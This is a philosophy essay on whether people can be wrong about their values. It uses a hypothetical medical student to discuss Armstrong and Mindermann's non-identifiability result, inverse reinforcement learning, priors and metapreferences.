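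Ana can be wrong about her values even if they are only partly settled. Suppose that in every mood and in any company she would rather work with patients than in a laboratory. If she believes that she doesn't care about patients, she is mistaken. She can also be mistaken in thinking that she values one career more than another. If nothing in her favours surgery over general practice or the reverse, she is wrong to believe that she values surgery more, and she would be just as wrong at thirty to believe that she had valued general practice more all along. Wentworth could fairly count both beliefs as wrong value estimates. But correcting them wouldn't resolve her conflict, because the correct estimate is that neither career comes first.

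Nobody has measured how much of what people value is unsettled in this way. But gaps are most likely between closely matched options, which are also the ones people agonise over. So even if most of Ana's values are settled, the unsettled ones could cause a large share of the conflicts she notices. That makes it less plausible that wrong estimates cause most of those conflicts.

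## Does calling a preference a mistake already rely on a metapreference?

Suppose one of Ana's friends says that her evenings of television show what she cares about and her talk of surgery is the mistake, while another says the reverse. Each friend has used some rule for telling values from errors and has to say where it came from. If people pick such rules according to which preferences they would like to have, the mistake view relies on metapreferences. Armstrong thought it did, since he held that metapreferences determine which preferences count as errors. This objection goes further than the sceptic's because it applies even where Ana's values have no gaps.

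### Five accounts of one student

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) states part of the objection mathematically. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, which is unrelated to the brain's reward signal, scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1 by how much the person wants it. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, so it contains all the person's good sense, bias and weakness of will.

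They then imagined an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is more than anyone could learn by watching. Even this observer can't work out the person's reward function, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour, if only by ignoring the rewards.

Suppose Ana faces only three situations. In each pair of scores below, the first is for what she does and the second is for what she could have done instead.

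| Situation | What Ana does | Rational Ana | Anti-rational Ana | Ana without preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free evening | Watches television instead of studying | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| An hour on the ward | Talks to a patient instead of practising stitches | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dinner with her father | Praises surgery instead of criticising it | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Rational Ana always chooses the option with the higher score. Anti-rational Ana hates television and patients, and always chooses the option with the lower score. The third Ana wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. All three accounts predict her behaviour perfectly.

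So do her friends' accounts. One friend scores studying above television and says that Ana chooses the higher-scoring option except on free evenings, when her willpower fails. The other scores criticising surgery above praising it and says that she chooses the higher-scoring option except in front of her father. Nothing else Ana does could rule out any of the five accounts, but how to help her depends very much on which one is right. For example, she would like a better television if she is rational, but would be glad if someone took hers away if she is anti-rational.

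A helper can't guarantee a small loss either. Suppose the best and worst plans for Ana differ by 10 points on one set of scores. On the opposite set, the best plan becomes the worst, so a plan that falls 3 points short of the best on one set falls 7 points short on the other. The two shortfalls add up to 10 for any plan, so one of them is at least 5. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result of this kind to conclude that a helper who can't rule out any preferences always risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

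Assuming that Ana is rational would rule out most of these accounts, but it would still leave some ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers two fields, one in economics and one in AI, that infer what people want from what they do. It gives a formula for changing a rational person's scores without changing their choices:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

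Here r(s, a) is the original score for action a in situation s, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, and β is the weight the person gives the next period relative to this one. The function h can assign any bonus to each situation. A person gains the bonus of the situation they are about to enter and loses the bonus of the one they are in.

For example, let β be 0.9 a year and give medical school a bonus of 10. Ana gains 9 by entering. If she leaves a year later, she loses 10, which is 9 when discounted to the time she entered. If she stays for good, she loses 1 every year, and those losses also add up to 9 when discounted. The bonus therefore makes no difference to what she should do, and we can't tell from her choices whether it is there.

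Each field adds its own assumptions to get an answer. Researchers can sometimes assume they know what a person wants, for example that a server wants to win the game, and work out the person's beliefs instead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far real behaviour can depart from the usual assumptions before those assumptions lead to wrong answers about preferences. They doubt that any simple model could fully capture how people's preferences lead to their behaviour.

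### Would the simplest account be the true one?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and anti-rational Ana sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an account. By this measure the strange accounts are very simple. A program that already produces Ana's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do whatever she does. And two minus signs, one for the scores and one for the planner, turn any account into its opposite. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, so they assumed a reasonable one.)

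The friends' accounts probably need longer programs, because they have to specify when Ana's willpower fails and by how much. An account of how random numbers influence what people will pay would likewise have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann offered this part of the argument only as a conjecture. They noted that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Asking Ana herself wouldn't solve the problem, because people's judgements of their own values and rationality depend on things as trivial as the order of the questions.

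A critic objected that the same argument would also count against the search for simple laws in physics. Someone could describe the universe as an empty void with a single law, that everything happens exactly as it did, yet nobody thinks this discredits the search. The critic also pointed out that the strange accounts contain a program for Ana's behaviour. If the shortest such program generates her behaviour from her actual wants and failings, a search for the simplest account would find those first. Armstrong replied that an account of her biases has to include information that her behaviour doesn't contain.

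The critic is right that the conjecture could be false, and also suspected that simplicity would not be enough. The best explanation of a brain might not divide it into wants and planning, and people would then have to argue about which parts to serve and which to correct. The minus signs are a problem even without the conjecture. They make one account at most a few characters longer than its opposite, and that is a weak basis for deciding whether Ana loves or hates her friends.

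### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. Alice has a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with two particular cards, which he is unlikely to have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet rather than folding. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites, but both lead her to match the bet.

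If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if that chance was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and match the bet if it was below half. But this works only if the reader knows what each part of the code represents, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argued that someone could know every part of a mind and how the parts connect, and still have to decide which part to call "beliefs" and which "preferences". Further assumptions would narrow the choice, for example that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, or that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises. He and Mindermann called these "normative assumptions" and thought people must share many of them, because people often agree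 about what somebody else wants. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* argued that the rule for extracting a person's preferences could be simpler than the preferences themselves.

Wentworth's model relies on an assumption of this kind, that pleasant feelings are evidence of values. Under that assumption, anti-rational Ana is very unlikely, since she would have to hate everything that delights her. But the feelings alone don't establish that people tend to value what delights them.

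Armstrong went further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that preferences are an interpretation people instinctively place on one another, not a fact about the world. He wrote that an AI system could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and "not be wrong". A reader called Veedrac answered that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this has made a factual error. He compared preferences to temperature. People can choose whether hotter things get higher or lower numbers, but some things are hotter than others on any scale.

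Armstrong still denied that an outside observer would have to find any particular preferences in people, but he thought it was enough that people can find them in themselves. Veedrac seems right about agony, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about behaviour, and agony is more than a way of behaving. The agony example doesn't help much with Ana's surgery, because she has both pleasant and unpleasant feelings about it, and her friends disagree about which to trust.

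### Who decided that calm counts?

Philosophers who define people's real preferences as those they would have under better conditions usually require full information, careful reflection, enough time and no pressure. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that these requirements are themselves metapreferences. Some people may feel that their true preferences emerge at more emotional times, and the paper cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. If Ana trusts what she feels in the middle of a busy shift, and her friend trusts what Ana says after a quiet weekend, they could disagree about what Ana really wants.

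The argument is weak against full information. As Sobel pointed out, telling Ana the truth about a surgeon's job is a way to find out her attitude to the real job. Calm could have a similar justification, and researchers could test it. After a quiet weekend, and again after a bad shift, they could ask Ana how she expects to feel on each of her next placements, then compare both sets of forecasts with what she reports at the time. If the calm forecasts were more accurate, her friend would have a reason to trust them that didn't depend on preferring a calm Ana. If they were no better and the friend still insisted on calm, that would be a metapreference. The forecasts she made after a bad shift might even be more accurate. The research on consistency doesn't show that they would be, since someone can give the same wrong answer every time.

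Freedom from pressure can matter for two reasons. Pressure makes people say they want things they don't want, so Ana's friend has reason to distrust what Ana says at dinner. But Ana might also object to her family's pressure even if it had left her with a real love of operating. That objection is about how she came to want surgery and doesn't show that she is wrong to think she wants it. Franklin and colleagues have a separate name for such objections, "preference-change preferences", but they don't distinguish them from doubts about accuracy in their argument about ideal conditions.

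### A disturbed signal

Wentworth had compared values to an apple on a screen, and extended the comparison to strange feelings. If the left half of the screen suddenly went blue, viewers would think something was wrong with the television, not that half the apple had become a blue square. People can likewise attribute an odd feeling to interference. A commenter agreed that people sometimes think this way but denied that anything makes it correct, because there is no real apple and viewers could just as well count the blue as part of the picture.

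The commenter's example was someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill. This person could say that the illness interferes with their feelings about singing, or that they value singing only when healthy. Both descriptions fit every feeling the person has, so no one could use evidence to choose between them.

The same choice arises for behaviour. Suppose a manipulative advertisement gets Ana to buy an expensive revision course. Her purchase alone doesn't show whether she wants the course whenever she has seen the advertisement, or whether the advertisement overrode what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss manipulation of this kind, think any reasonable starting assumptions would make the first reading very unlikely.

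The commenter's most serious case was Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which people would get a wonderful simulated life and forget having entered the machine. Some people are horrified because they care about the world and not only about their impressions of it. Others see no problem, since life inside would feel better and they would never know it was simulated.

Each side can explain the other's feelings as an error. Someone who would enter the machine can attribute the horror to a fear of strange machines, while someone who would refuse can compare the machine's appeal to that of heroin. The commenter expected some people to enter and others to refuse even after as much reflection as possible.

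The commenter then noticed a problem with this argument. People who refuse may want more strongly to know the truth, or resent deception more. Those attitudes are values that come from their feelings of reward, so perhaps each person's rewards do settle which rule that person should use. This defends the rule by letting one value decide which of a person's other feelings count, much as a metapreference does.

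### Different starting points

Wentworth replied that this is ordinary uncertainty about a latent variable, as with the temperature of a gas. The two people may have different feelings, and both could then be right about themselves. If their feelings are much the same, he thought they must differ in their priors, the probabilities they assign before considering the evidence.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Ana and her sister both feel horror at the experience machine, and each wonders whether she cares about living in the real world. Suppose anyone who cares would certainly feel horror, and anyone who doesn't has a 0.5 chance of feeling it. They then try the machine for a few minutes at a time, keeping their memories, and the horror persists. Suppose the chance of it persisting is 0.9 for someone who cares and 0.1 for someone who doesn't.

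| Probability that she cares about the real world | At the start | After feeling horror | After the horror persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Her sister | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The sisters began far apart, and the same evidence brought them much closer. Neither had to wish for one desire over another. A prior is a belief about how likely something is, so people can have different priors without different metapreferences. Wentworth's reply succeeds to this extent.

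It succeeds here because the sisters agree about what the persistent horror would show. Suppose Ana's sister instead thinks that repeated sessions would teach anyone to dread the machine, so the horror would persist just as often in people who don't care about the real world. Her probability would then stay at 0.33. If the sisters disagreed like this about every possible test, they could share all their feelings and never agree about what the feelings meant, and nobody could show that either sister is mistaken. Priors help even less with the singer, because the two descriptions predict the same feelings in every test.

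### Rules that people use for everything else

People use many of the same rules to spot mistakes about values as they use to spot other mistakes. Ana discounts her pride in surgery because she would feel just as proud of any career that pleased her father. Similarly, a doctor treats a headache as poor evidence of illness if the patient has taken a drug that gives everyone headaches. Nobody would call the doctor's rule a preference about illnesses.

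Such rules always go beyond the data. However many sunrises people have seen, they can't deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming, roughly, that the future will resemble the past. Relying on that assumption doesn't make astronomy a matter of preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, taken alone, puts the study of preferences in a similar position, since it shows only that observers must assume something beyond what they observe.

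The comparison with astronomy is imperfect, because we can check the prediction about the sun tomorrow morning, but nothing Ana does will show whether she is anti-rational, since all five accounts predict the same behaviour. Wentworth's model is easier to test, because its predictions about what she will enjoy next year can turn out wrong. But in the singer's case, even a perfect record of feelings would fit both descriptions.

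Ana's wish that she cared less about prestige is a metapreference, because it is about which desires to have. Another rule is that a feeling is weak evidence of her values if she would have it whatever her values were. This rule is a standard for judging evidence. It is also about her desires, but it doesn't favour any of them.

People can confuse the two, and one test is whether they would keep the rule if it gave an answer they disliked. If Ana discounts her pride for this reason, she should also discount her dread of the dissecting room if its smell would make her feel sick whatever she valued. Discounting the dread makes surgery look better, whereas discounting the pride made it look worse. If she applies the rule only to feelings she wants to be rid of, she is relying on a metapreference.

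Caring about evidence is itself a preference, but it is a preference for accurate beliefs and doesn't favour one desire over another. Ana can also be wrong about her values without caring whether she is.

The objection therefore shows that the mistake view needs assumptions that evidence can't supply, but not that these assumptions are metapreferences. It comes closest to showing that when two descriptions fit everything a person does and feels but lead to different choices, because then a metapreference may be the only way to decide between them. The experience machine could be such a case, but the singer's case usually isn't, because both descriptions lead to the same choice, which is to wait until the illness is over.

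### What Ana's friend can claim

Most of what a friend might say about Ana's mistakes survives the objection:

| What the friend says | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Surgeons don't get to know their patients as she thinks they do | Facts about the job |
| The smell makes her feel sick, so her dread of anatomy shows little about surgery | A standard for judging evidence |
| She has operated for years without enjoying it, so she probably doesn't value it | The assumption that feelings are evidence of values |
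| What she says when rested counts for more than what she says when exhausted | A standard for judging evidence if rested Ana predicts her feelings better, and otherwise a metapreference |
| She loves her father's praise, but that isn't the real Ana | A metapreference, either hers or the friend's |

Evidence can show how far her wish to be a surgeon depends on her father's praise. Suppose she learns that he would be just as pleased if she became a family doctor, and she then loses interest in surgery. She was probably wrong to think she valued surgery for its own sake. Her friend can say so without taking a view on whether a father's praise is worth wanting.

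But the same evidence suggests that she does value her father's good opinion. If the friend dismisses that as interference on the grounds that adults shouldn't choose careers to please their parents, the friend is applying a metapreference that may not be Ana's. Even if Ana shares it and wishes her father's opinion mattered less to her, she wouldn't be wrong to believe that it does matter to her.
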